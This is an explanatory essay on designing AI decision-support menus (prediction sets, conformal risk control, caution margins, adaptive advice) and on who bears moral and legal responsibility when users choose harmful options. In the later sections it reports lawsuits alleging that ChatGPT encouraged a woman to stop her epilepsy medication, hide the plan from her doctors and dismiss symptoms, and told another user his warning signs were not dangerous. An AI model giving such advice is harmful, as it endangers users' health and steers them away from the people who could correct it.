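The assumption could fail. Someone who is sure the answer is cat might start to doubt it when the only options are cat and dog. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), an earlier paper by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, acknowledges that the assumption compares two answers, only one of which is ever given, so not even an experiment can validate it. In a sensitivity analysis, their algorithms' performance fell gradually as violations of the assumption increased.

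A weaker version, *interventional monotonicity*, requires only that people are right at least as often, on average, with a shorter set that contains the right answer as with a longer one. Researchers can test this by giving sets of different lengths to different people. It does not determine the average harm $H$, but it does put limits on it. If $L$ is the share of decisions where the person was right alone and the set omits the answer, then

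$$L \;\le\; H \;\le\; L + P(\text{wrong alone, answer in the set}).$$

The upper limit holds because, when the set includes the right answer, people make no more mistakes with it than they would alone. Suppose doctors made 1,000 decisions alone and got 770 right. The set would have omitted the right answer in 20 of those 770 cases and included it in 180 of the 230 that the doctors got wrong. The harm is then between 2% and 20%. The upper limit can be very loose: if the set contained every possible answer, nobody's decision would change, but the upper limit would still be 23%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap between the limits is often large. To promise harm below 5% in this example, a designer has to rely on the assumption that nobody can test.

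### Choosing how short the menu can be

*Conformal risk control* is a statistical method for choosing a setting so that an average loss stays below a limit. Here the loss is counterfactual harm. Let $n$ be the number of past unaided decisions, and $h(\lambda)$ the number that the system would have spoiled at setting $\lambda$. For a limit $\alpha$, the designer picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

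$$\frac{h(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The added 1 counts the next case as one the system will spoil. If the assumption holds and new cases come from the same population as the old ones, the expected harm in the next case is at most $\alpha$. With 99 past decisions, the system may spoil up to four at a limit of 5%, but none at a limit of 1%. With fewer than 99 decisions, no shortened menu can be certified at 1%, so the system has to show every option. Users then rely on their own judgement, which is safe if that judgement is good.

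The limit applies to the average harm across all patients. A system that causes harm in 5% of decisions overall could do so in 1% of decisions for nine-tenths of patients and 41% for the remaining tenth. Straitouri and colleagues recognise that controlling only the average could lead to large disparities between demographic groups.

They tested the method on 32,431 answers from 145 people who had sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories without help. They used a tenth of the data to choose $\lambda$ and the rest to check the result, repeated this 50 times, and tried five classifiers. The chosen settings usually kept harm below the limit, though they were often more cautious than necessary. Every menu shorter than the full list caused some harm. The settings that gave the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so a designer who keeps to that limit has to give up some correct answers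 overall to avoid causing errors where people would have been right without help.

Those 145 people had worked alone, so the researchers had to use a model of how people choose to predict how accurate they would be with prediction sets. They also examined a larger data set of 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had chosen from actual sets. The trade-off appeared there too, which confirms its accuracy side with real users, but the harm figures still depend on the untestable assumption.

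The method also counts every wrong answer as equally harmful. That matters little for photographs, but in medicine it would mean treating a missed brain haemorrhage like a missed cold. In the closest medical example that Straitouri and colleagues cite, a Google tool that suggests several possible skin conditions improved doctors' and nurses' diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. A hospital cannot tell from that figure alone how many correct diagnoses the tool spoiled.

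Narrowing the menu can also work when one decision leads to another. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. Players whose options an AI agent had narrowed did about 30% better than people playing alone, and over 2% better than the agent itself. These are average scores, so some players may still have lost a good move they would have found alone.

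### Starting from the user's own list

A system can also ask for the user's ideas before showing its own. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, consider a doctor who lists the diagnoses they think possible. The system then removes unlikely ones and adds others that the doctor may have missed. If $Y$ is the right answer, $D$ the doctor's list and $C$ the revised one, the designer sets two requirements:

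$$P(Y \notin C \mid Y \in D) \le \varepsilon, \qquad P(Y \in C \mid Y \notin D) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The system may drop the right answer in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases where the doctor had listed it, and must add it in at least a share $1-\delta$ of the cases where the doctor had missed it. The shortest lists that meet both requirements use one cut-off score for the doctor's suggestions and another for everything else. The guarantee covers only what is on the revised list, so it needs no assumption about how people react to shorter lists, but the doctor can still pick the wrong item.

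On the noisiest photographs, two-item human lists contained the right answer 80% of the time. The revised lists contained it 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 items. In a diagnosis test, GPT-5 raised the share of lists containing the right answer from 87% to 93% and shortened the lists from an average of 1.95 items to 1.65. The older GPT-4o also reached 93%, but its lists averaged 3.14 items. Nobody used the revised lists in these tests. The researchers built the photograph lists by pooling existing answers from several people, and the diagnosis lists came from synthetic patient records.

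In another version, the system adjusts the cut-offs after every case, loosening them when it has excluded too many right answers and tightening them when it has excluded fewer than allowed. This works even if users change how they write their lists, but someone has to supply the right answer after each case, and in medicine that answer may arrive years later or never.

*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the idea to conversations. Users choose when the system has to keep an answer, such as when they have proposed it at any point, or only when they have proposed it two rounds in a row. The researchers tested this on a picture-reasoning task with real people and on medical diagnosis with language models in place of users. The system kept to the chosen limits in both, and tightening or loosening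 them changed people's accuracy in predictable ways. The medical result is weaker evidence, because simulated users were a poor guide to real ones in the chatbot study by Bean and colleagues.

### Recommending only what clears a margin

Prediction sets suit questions that have one right answer. Treatments have values, and a user needs to know whether any of them is better than doing nothing. A cautious system recommends treatment $i$ only if its estimate $x_i$, less a margin for random error, is still above the outside option:

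$$x_i - z\sigma_i > 0,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the error and $z$ sets the degree of caution. With $z = 1.645$, a treatment that is no better than nothing passes 5% of the time.

In the earlier example, every treatment was truly worth −0.5 and the error had a standard deviation of 1. Without a margin, at least one harmful treatment looked helpful 67% of the time with three treatments and 97.5% of the time with ten. The margin reduced these figures to about 5% and 15%. Shrinking the estimates towards 0 instead would have left them at 67% and 97.5%.

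The price is that good treatments also fail to pass. The table shows how often a single treatment would be recommended, with the same invented patients as before:

| Records | Error | Worth +1, no margin | Worth +1, margin | Worth −0.5, no margin | Worth −0.5, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.0 | 84% | 26% | 31% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 98% | 64% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 0.25 | nearly 100% | 99% | 2% | 0.01% |

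A group with 400 records gets the good treatment almost every time, while a group with 25 records gets it about a quarter of the time, although it works equally well for both groups. Caution therefore makes the people with the least data the least likely to get the treatment, and they were also the most exposed to harm without caution. The gap can persist, as in the ECMO example, because few new records appear.

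A longer list of candidates requires a larger margin, which makes the good treatment more likely to be rejected. The margin has to rise to about 2.57 standard deviations to keep the chance of recommending anything at 5% when all ten treatments are worthless. With 25 records, the good treatment then passes only 6% of the time.

Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on how common good treatments are. Suppose each treatment is worth either +1 or −0.5, and there are 25 records for each. The margin improves the average result only if fewer than about 20% of treatments are good. If a designer counts a point of harm as four times as bad as a point of missed benefit, the margin is worthwhile as long as no more than about half are good. How much weight to give harm is a value judgement that the data can't settle, and a patient with a serious illness might judge it differently from the designer.

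These percentages come from arithmetic, not from a trial with patients. Unlike a warning, the rule works even if users don't notice or understand it. Bastani and colleagues describe a related approach that searches for the policy most likely to show a statistically significant improvement, rather than the one with the highest expected result.

### Silence, the outside option and stated uncertainty

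When no option passes the margin, the system can decline to recommend one. The user then has to rely on whatever is available without the system, which may be a competent doctor or no treatment at all. A blank screen also does not show whether the system found no treatment that helps or had too few records of similar patients. In the second case, the patient might want to join a trial or see a specialist.

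Adding "no treatment" to the menu gives the user a useful comparison, but it fails if the other numbers are inflated. With three treatments that are each worth −0.5 and errors of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about +0.35, so a user who compares it with the 0 beside "no treatment" will usually choose the treatment. If the screen shows each estimate minus its margin, the top figure averages about −1.3, and doing nothing correctly looks better. The prediction-set experiments did not test such an option, since every photograph had a correct label.

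The system could instead show the whole range. An estimate of +1 with a standard deviation of 1 would appear as "between −0.6 and +2.6". Caution would then disadvantage people from groups with few records less, because they would still see the option and could decide how much risk to accept. Someone who has already tried everything else might reasonably choose it. But users would again have to avoid harm themselves, and showing the range works only if they act on it and not just on the midpoint.

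Some evidence suggests that people can use advice that expresses uncertainty. Noorani and colleagues cite a finding by Babbar and colleagues that advice given as a set can make people more accurate. A range also shows users which recommendations are uncertain, unlike the general warnings that Vicente and Matute tested.

### Help that adapts to the user

A system could also decide when to give advice and how much. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with short descriptions of fictitious people, for each of whom participants had to choose the better of two sets of exercises. The AI was right 75% of the time. On each question, the system could give one of four kinds of help:

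- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a recommendation and explanation only if the participant asked for them

The researchers randomly gave 142 people different kinds of help, then used reinforcement learning to work out which kind led to the most correct answers in each of 64 situations. The situations differed in factors such as the topic of the question, the participant's earlier answers and whether the AI was uncertain. They also took account of *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking.

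In 2026, Harvard SEAS, the engineering school where the work began, reported results from two experiments with 316 and 964 participants. People with the adaptive help made significantly more accurate decisions than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases they also did better than both the AI alone and people alone.

This is good evidence that the timing of advice matters, but the experiments made the task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers told the system whether the AI's answer was right, so it did not have to estimate the AI's uncertainty. Buçinca and colleagues chose this setup to limit confounding, and they say it is unrealistic.

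An invented calculation shows how much could depend on this. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone and follow any advice they see. If they always see the AI's recommendation, they are right 75% of the time. If the system withholds exactly the wrong recommendations, they are right in

$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.60 = 90\%$$

of cases. If it catches only half of the wrong ones, the figure is 82.5%. A real system would also withhold some good advice by mistake.

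Adaptive help was less effective at building people's own skills. A version designed for learning taught people more than one designed for accuracy only in the smaller experiment, and only among those with a low need for cognition. These people seldom asked for help when it was optional, while those with a high need for cognition asked more than twice as often. Giving advice only when users press a button would therefore protect some from unnecessary influence but might leave others without help they need.

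Other researchers have adapted different parts of the design. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* presents Modiste, a tool that learns which form of support suits each person, starting with no information about them. *Adaptively Grouped Contextual Bandits for Heterogeneous Human-AI Decision Making with Conformal* adjusts the length of prediction sets. It groups similar people and tasks together, then splits the groups when the data show important differences. This should help when there are few records for each person. The method did better than existing ones on simulated data and on records of real human decisions. It also relies on the pattern that a shorter set helps when it still contains the right answer.

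### Errors that the margin does not cover

All of these designs depend on the estimates and records being wrong only in ways that the designer has allowed for. The margin $z\sigma_i$ covers random error, and more records make it smaller, but they do not reduce a fixed bias such as one from confounding. Suppose a treatment is worth −0.5 and a bias of +1 makes it look worth +0.5:

| Records | Margin | Chance of recommending the harmful treatment |
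|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.64 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 400 | 0.41 | 64% |
| 1,600 | 0.21 | 99% |

The system becomes more likely to recommend the harmful treatment as the data accumulate. Bastani and colleagues' dose-curve example is the extreme case, because with infinitely many records the margin is zero and the system still recommends the dose that does no good. A designer could add an allowance for bias to the margin, but can't tell from the records how large that allowance should be.

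Predicting the wrong target causes the same problem. A feed that predicts clicks from billions of records has almost no random error, so a margin based on that error would remove almost no posts, however bad they are for the people who click on them. The stated ranges around its predictions would be narrow, and an adaptive system that withholds advice when uncertainty is high would still give it.

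Prediction sets also depend on the recorded answer being correct. Suppose a hospital uses oximeter readings to label past patients as having "enough" oxygen or "too little". A doctor sees a patient struggling to breathe and correctly judges that the patient has too little oxygen, but the oximeter reads too high, so the patient is labelled "enough". The calibration counts the doctor as wrong, so a set that leaves out "too little" appears to do no harm in that case.

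## Who is morally responsible when the user picked the option

No menu design catches every error, so some users will still pick options that harm them. Suppose a clinic's advisory service offers a patient three treatments and a "no treatment" button. Each treatment has a true value of −0.5 compared with no treatment. The patient picks one of the treatments and ends up worse off. A hospital network supplied the training records, a company developed the service and the clinic offered it to patients, but only the patient chose the treatment.

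### The case for leaving it with the patient

One position is that the patient's choice transfers responsibility from everyone else to the patient. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a free, deliberate and informed human act breaks the causal chain between an earlier event and a later harm. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) discusses their example of someone who throws a lit cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are about to go out, a second person, acting independently, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré thought people would call the second person the cause, although there would have been no fire without the cigarette, but would trace the fire back to the cigarette if a light breeze had revived the flames instead. McClure and colleagues later tested versions of this example, and participants rated a person who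 fanned the flames as a more important cause than the wind.

If the patient is like the person with the petrol, the company only created a situation that the patient then used.

Anti-paternalists reach a similar conclusion because they value letting people run their own lives. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to override their decisions. Some patients would accept a risky treatment for a small chance of recovery, and a service that hid every such option would make that decision for them and imply that they could not be trusted with it. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, calls this a symbolic reason to want a choice, and gives the example of teenagers who feel humiliated when their mothers insist on choosing their clothes. On this view, adults who claim the right to decide should also accept the results.

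This argument has three requirements:

- The patient needs *information* about what the treatment is likely to do. The person with the petrol knew that petrol burns. Mill himself thought an official could hold someone back from an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because that person does not want to fall into the river.
- The patient needs *competence* to understand and weigh this particular decision. Someone who manages their own money well may still be unable to interpret a predicted treatment effect.
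- The patient needs an *acceptable alternative*. Hart and Honoré did not count an act as free if panic or a legal or moral obligation drove it.

They changed their minds about what "deliberate" means. In the first edition of their book, an act broke the causal chain only if the person intended the consequence. Few patients intend to harm themselves, so almost no patient's act would meet that test. In the second edition they called this a mistake and required only that the person treat the situation as an opportunity to act. Summers finds that experiments support requiring the person to be informed, but conflict on the role of intention. As of 2018, he finds, nobody had tested whether people also require the act to be free.

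He also argues that Hart and Honoré's theory is best read as describing how people and judges pick out causes. Even if most people would call the patient the cause, concluding that the patient should bear the loss requires a further moral argument.

Another weakness of the comparison with the fire is that the cigarette only gave the second person an opportunity to act, while a recommendation gives the patient a reason to. A company that recommends a treatment also wants patients to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* suggests that people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they merely give them an opportunity to do.

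### What the people who set the menu owe

Scanlon thinks that arguments about transfer put too much weight on the moment of choosing. He imagines that his gym is closing and has told members to collect their belongings by 1 April. He means to go, forgets, and loses his shoes and tennis racquet. He never decided to give them up, but the gym has treated him fairly because it gave him a reasonable chance to keep them. Having a choice under suitable conditions justifies the result, whether or not he ever made one.

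Scanlon's account, first set out in *The Significance of Choice* (1986), moves attention from the patient's state of mind to what the clinic and the company did. It starts from people's reasons for wanting outcomes to depend on their choices. One reason is that choosing for themselves often gets them better results, but this depends on the conditions. If a restaurant's menu is in Chinese and Scanlon can't read it, he might do better to let someone else order. Inflated treatment estimates are worse than an unreadable menu in one respect, because the patient has no reason to ask for help.

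Having to choose can also be a burden. A patient who picked the harmful treatment may feel guilt that they would not have felt if a doctor had picked it.

Scanlon treats a warning as a form of protection and asks whether it gives the person as much protection as they could reasonably demand. The answer depends on what is at stake, what else the person could do and how much more protection would burden others. The gym cannot keep old shoes for ever. In the treatment case, the company could check its estimates against a trial, or ask how many similar patients the records contain. The patient can do neither, and has much more to lose than the owner of the shoes. On Scanlon's account, the company is still answerable if it skipped affordable checks, even if it provided a "no treatment" button.

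A harder case is a clear warning that few people read. *Scanlon on substantive responsibility* (Voorhoeve 2007) starts from the common view that preventing harm people cannot avoid takes priority over preventing harm they could avoid by choosing well. But what counts as avoidable is disputed. An unread warning protects people very little if the value of a choice depends on how they actually tend to choose, but a great deal if it depends on what they could have achieved by choosing well. *Harmful Choices* (2013) finds both accounts vulnerable because they explain the importance of choice only by its value, or potential value, to the person choosing. The dispute matters most for warnings that users could act on. If the company's estimates are wrong and nothing on the screen indicates this, the patient is poorly protected on either account.

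In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Serena Olsaretti holds that people are responsible only for their voluntary choices, and that a choice is not voluntary if they made it because they had no acceptable alternative. An objective standard of well-being determines which alternatives are acceptable. In one of her examples, a woman is free to leave the desert city where she lives, but she would die crossing the desert. She stays because she has no acceptable alternative, so her choice is free but not voluntary.

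By this test, two patients who see the same screen can differ in responsibility. Doing nothing has a value of 0 for both, but that is only the baseline for measuring the treatments. Doing nothing may be perfectly acceptable for a patient with mild back pain, but not for one with a disease that will soon take their sight. If the second patient chose a treatment because doing nothing was unacceptable, they did not choose voluntarily. Olsaretti also accepts that people's beliefs can affect whether they choose voluntarily. A patient who wrongly thinks they have to pick a treatment may therefore lack responsibility, even though the screen had a button for doing nothing.

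Libertarians often object that what matters is whether anyone violated individual rights. The company did not cause the disease, and it may have had the right to leave a better treatment off its menu. *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* (2022) argues that libertarians could accept Olsaretti's account of voluntary action without giving up their position. The objection does identify a limit of her test, which can show that the patient is not responsible but not that the company is. To show that, one has to know whether the company could have offered something better.

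Joseph Raz adds in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. He describes a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat and sleep, but he has no important choices, so he does not lead an autonomous life. By the same reasoning, three similar harmful drugs give a patient little more choice than one. However, Raz is concerned with a person's life as a whole, and one bad set of options does not make a life unfree. His condition applies more strongly when a chronically ill patient has to use a service for years because the clinic offers nothing else.

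### Hidden risks, false exits and invited trust

The table applies three of these tests to four versions of the case:

| What the patient faced | Free and informed act (Hart and Honoré) | Voluntary choice (Olsaretti) | Enough protection (Scanlon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm stated clearly, doing nothing acceptable | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Hidden risk | No | Yes | No |
| No acceptable way out | Doubtful | No | Depends on what else the clinic could offer |
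| Invited reliance | Doubtful | Yes | Probably not |

The argument that responsibility passes to the user is most convincing in the first row, where the treatment is clearly described on screen as worse than nothing. Few people would pick such a treatment, and those who do probably have their own reasons, so the argument works best for the patients who are least often harmed by mistake.

In the second row, the patient picks a treatment because it looks good, and doing nothing would have been acceptable. This choice meets Olsaretti's condition, but she presents the condition as necessary for responsibility and does not claim it is sufficient. Responsibility does not pass to the patient here, because the patient was not told about the risk. Whether the company concealed the risk or did not know about it makes little difference to the patient's responsibility, but it does affect how much blame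 the company deserves.

A "no treatment" button can also fail to give the patient a real alternative. An insurer might stop paying for care if the patient declines, or the clinic might have no other appointments for six months. If the clinic imposed the restriction, it helped remove the patient's alternative and shares responsibility for the result. If the disease leaves no good alternative and the clinic offered the best care available, the patient's choice may be involuntary even though no one wronged them.

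The last row covers services that encourage people to trust them. For example, a company might advertise "treatments chosen for you", present the ranking with great confidence, and tell users in its terms and conditions to verify everything with a doctor. Scanlon allows that a signature can bind someone who did not read a form, but only if they should reasonably have understood what they were signing, and he adds that high stakes may call for more. Patients did not act unreasonably if they relied on the service as the company encouraged them to. Although the company can fairly reply that everyone knows software makes mistakes, the tissue experiments showed that people can know a system's error rate quite accurately and still not know which of its recommendations are wrong.

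Sen's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* describes a lawsuit filed in October 2026, in which the parents of Bowen Wan allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication, hide the plan from her doctors and dismiss worrying symptoms. If this is true, the chatbot invited her to rely on it and discouraged her from seeking help that might have corrected its advice. OpenAI says that the case involved an older version and that ChatGPT is no substitute for professional care.

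### When blame falls on the nearest person

Even if these arguments show who ought to answer for a harm, people may blame someone else. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology's reputation, because the blame falls on the nearest human operator.

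One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters, but the early headlines blamed human error.

The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is closer to the patient's case. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When an accident arises from the way the pilot and the software interact, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. A company could evaluate an advisory service in the same way. If the service's job is to supply suggestions and the user's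 job is to judge them, any harmful choice counts by definition as the user's mistake.

Elish does not claim that blame is always misplaced. The Therac-25, a radiation machine of the 1980s, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish expects misplaced blame to be more likely soon after a well-publicised accident, but her cases cannot show how common it is.

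Unlike a pilot or a plant operator, a patient is usually both the person who chose the option and the person harmed by it. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. They might not complain to the company either, which would keep the harm out of its records.

### Whether nobody might be responsible

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning after its makers have finished it can behave in ways that neither they nor its operators could foresee, so it would be unfair to blame them, and the machine is not a suitable target either.

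Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, including asking for an explanation, judging someone's character and imposing sanctions. Even if nobody predicted an outcome, people can require a company to explain it and put it right, and they can adapt these practices to new kinds of machine.

Matthias's argument is weaker for advisory optimisers than it first appears, because developers can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing each instance. With three harmful treatments and noisy estimates, developers could calculate in advance how often at least one treatment would look helpful, even though they couldn't know which. A company that never made this calculation cannot excuse itself by saying it didn't expect the particular recommendation. The same applies to confounding and selective labels, which statisticians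 have understood for decades.

Even reasonable care would not reveal some errors, such as a fault in a measuring device that nobody yet had reason to suspect. In such cases it may be right to blame nobody. The company should still explain what happened and fix it, as Tigard argues, but that is different from being blamed, so he and Matthias are partly arguing about different things.

More often, blame is hard to assign because too many people contributed. Elish summarises four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996: many people work on a system, everyone treats bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

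In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring a human to make the final decision does not solve this problem, even if it puts at least one person clearly in charge. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The requirement also makes a flawed system easier to defend, because an agency can point to the human safeguard without fixing the flaw. Green proposes that agencies first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

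Green wrote about officials who oversee government software, but his argument extends to users who decide for themselves, since they are often no better at spotting a system's errors. By Green's standard, a company that relies on patients to reject bad recommendations should have evidence that real users reject them more often than good ones. Without that evidence, the "no treatment" button may protect the company more than the patient.

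### Cause, blame and compensation

The word "responsible" has several meanings, which can apply to different people. Scanlon (2019), in *Health Care and Responsibility*, separates claims that justify blame from claims that limit what others owe a person. A patient who misread the screen while in pain may deserve no blame, but whether the clinic owes them anything is a separate question. "Responsible" can also mean having caused a harm, which a person can do without being at fault.

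Suppose two hospital networks each sold the company records that omitted how ill the patients were, and either set alone would have put the harmful treatments on the menu. Under the usual test of causation, a contribution caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. By that test, neither network caused the harm, because each one's records would have produced the same menu without the other's.

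The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a better test for such cases. A contribution counts as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The first network's records, the company's method and the patient's choice were together sufficient, but would not have been sufficient without those records. The second network's records are a necessary part of another such set. Both networks therefore contributed to the harm, as did the company and the patient.

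Blame depends on what each party knew and could have done. If one network told the company that severity was missing from the records it supplied, and another concealed the same omission, only the second deserves blame for its records. The company also deserves blame if it ignored the first network's warning. The patients whose records went into the data contributed to the result too, but nobody would blame them.

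Someone who deserves no blame can still owe compensation. According to the encyclopedia, a person can "bear the risk" of a machine or animal they own, even if they did not contribute to the harm. There is a good moral argument for treating the company this way, because it profits from the service, can spread the cost of injuries across all its users, and is best placed to correct the system. The patient probably can't find out which records caused the error, but the company can compensate the patient first and then seek money from the network that misled it.

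The main argument against compensating injured patients is that someone has to pay for it. If the price rises or the company withdraws the service, patients with no other source of advice may be worse off. This is a reason to limit the amount or to share it between companies through insurance, but it does not justify leaving the injured patient with the whole loss from a service that benefits everyone else. If the patient ignored a clear and usable warning, it may be fair for them to bear part of the loss.

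### How people assign blame in experiments

People's judgements about causes partly reflect their views about who should have behaved differently. Summers describes an experiment by Knobe and Fraser about a university receptionist's pens. Only administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors usually take them too. One day a professor and an assistant each take a pen, leaving the receptionist none for an important message. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average rating of 2.2 to the statement that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same statement about the assistant.

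A notice telling users to check every recommendation might work in a similar way. It gives the patient a rule to break, which could make them look more like the cause even if they had no way to check. Nobody appears to have tested this. Psychologists also disagree about whether rule-breaking affects judgements of cause directly or because people first decide whom to blame.

Medicine provides more direct evidence. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2020) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults read one of four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard care, a physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the physician's decision caused harm. Participants judged physicians less harshly for accepting advice to provide standard care than for rejecting it. Rejecting advice to provide nonstandard care gave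 physicians no similar protection.

In a study led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented cases against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants judged radiologists more harshly if an AI system had found what they missed. This is reasonable up to a point, because such a radiologist had an extra warning, but the value of that warning depends on how often the system raises false alarms. In one comparison, telling participants the AI's error rate reduced support for the patient's side from about half to a third, according to Medicine@Brown (2025).

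*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a later experiment with 282 participants, varied whether a radiologist looked at a scan once or twice. The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion either way, but nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they looked once, compared with 53% when they looked twice. The second look may have suggested greater care, although the study did not test why opinions differed.

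Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that mock jurors were less likely to hold a radiologist liable for a missed finding if the AI had missed it too. A doctor who expects this has a reason to agree with the AI and may follow bad advice to avoid blame, which adds to automation bias and makes the doctor's independent judgement less useful to the patient.

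Outside medicine, *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. If both did, participants blamed the machine less than when it made the same mistake alone. This finding is closer to Elish's crumple zone than the radiology results are, because the radiology participants judged only the doctor and could not blame the company.

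None of these experiments involved a patient choosing their own treatment from a menu. A patient has less training than a radiologist, so people might expect less of the patient. But the harm falls on the patient alone, and people may be quicker to say that someone who hurt only themselves has nobody else to blame.

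## What the law does with the user's choice

The mock jurors in those experiments judged doctors. Two lawsuits against OpenAI, including the one over Bowen Wan's death, concern people who followed a chatbot's advice about their own health. Both cases are at an early stage, and the claimants' accounts are still allegations.

Wan, a 31-year-old with severe epilepsy, took 400 milligrams a day of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine. Her parents allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o gave her a day-by-day schedule for reducing the dose to zero in about 25 days. She died on or about 12 February, about two days after her last dose, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued on 27 October, claiming negligence, defective design and the unlicensed practice of medicine, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During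 ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor from Florida, survived blood clots that blocked arteries in both his lungs in July 2025. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed in July, alleges that GPT-4o had told him to stay in his recliner, and not to treat his condition as serious until he'd had at least eight to ten more episodes of dizziness and unstable blood pressure. It also alleges that, hours before the blockage, the chatbot told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous".

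Both claimants have to show that the advice made a difference. If Wan would have stopped the drug anyway, or Winters would have stayed at home anyway, even bad advice may not have caused the injury. Winters has some evidence of what he might otherwise have done, because he says relatives were urging him to see a doctor.

### Product, service or speech

If a defective product injures someone, US law usually makes the manufacturer pay even if it was careful. A company that provides a service is usually liable only for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. If a company's advice counts as speech, the First Amendment may protect the company from either kind of claim.

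Courts have been reluctant to treat advice in books as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might also be a product.

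*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major legal test for a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following conversations with a character on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Moody's, the credit-rating company, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) report that Conway treated the chatbot as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, reports that it remained undecided whether the chatbot was a product.

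Each account is partly right. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She ruled before anyone had presented evidence, and the case settled before trial, so no higher court has reviewed the distinction.

It is also hard to apply to advice. Wan's parents argue that OpenAI designed a system that would write such a schedule. If they argued only that the schedule was wrong, their case would resemble the one about the mushroom book. But a chatbot's training determines its advice, so almost any complaint about bad advice can become a complaint about design. The mushroom case will be nearly irrelevant to chatbots if courts accept this, and users will have little more protection than readers if they don't.

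OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product, and has called it a "software based service" in the cases that a Californian judge joined in February 2026 as the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order lets one judge manage the cases together but does not decide whether the claims are valid. OpenAI makes the same argument in cases about violence against other people. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that in October the company told a federal court in Florida that ChatGPT can't be considered a product. The claimants amended their suits, and in November Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI had again asked the court to dismiss them.

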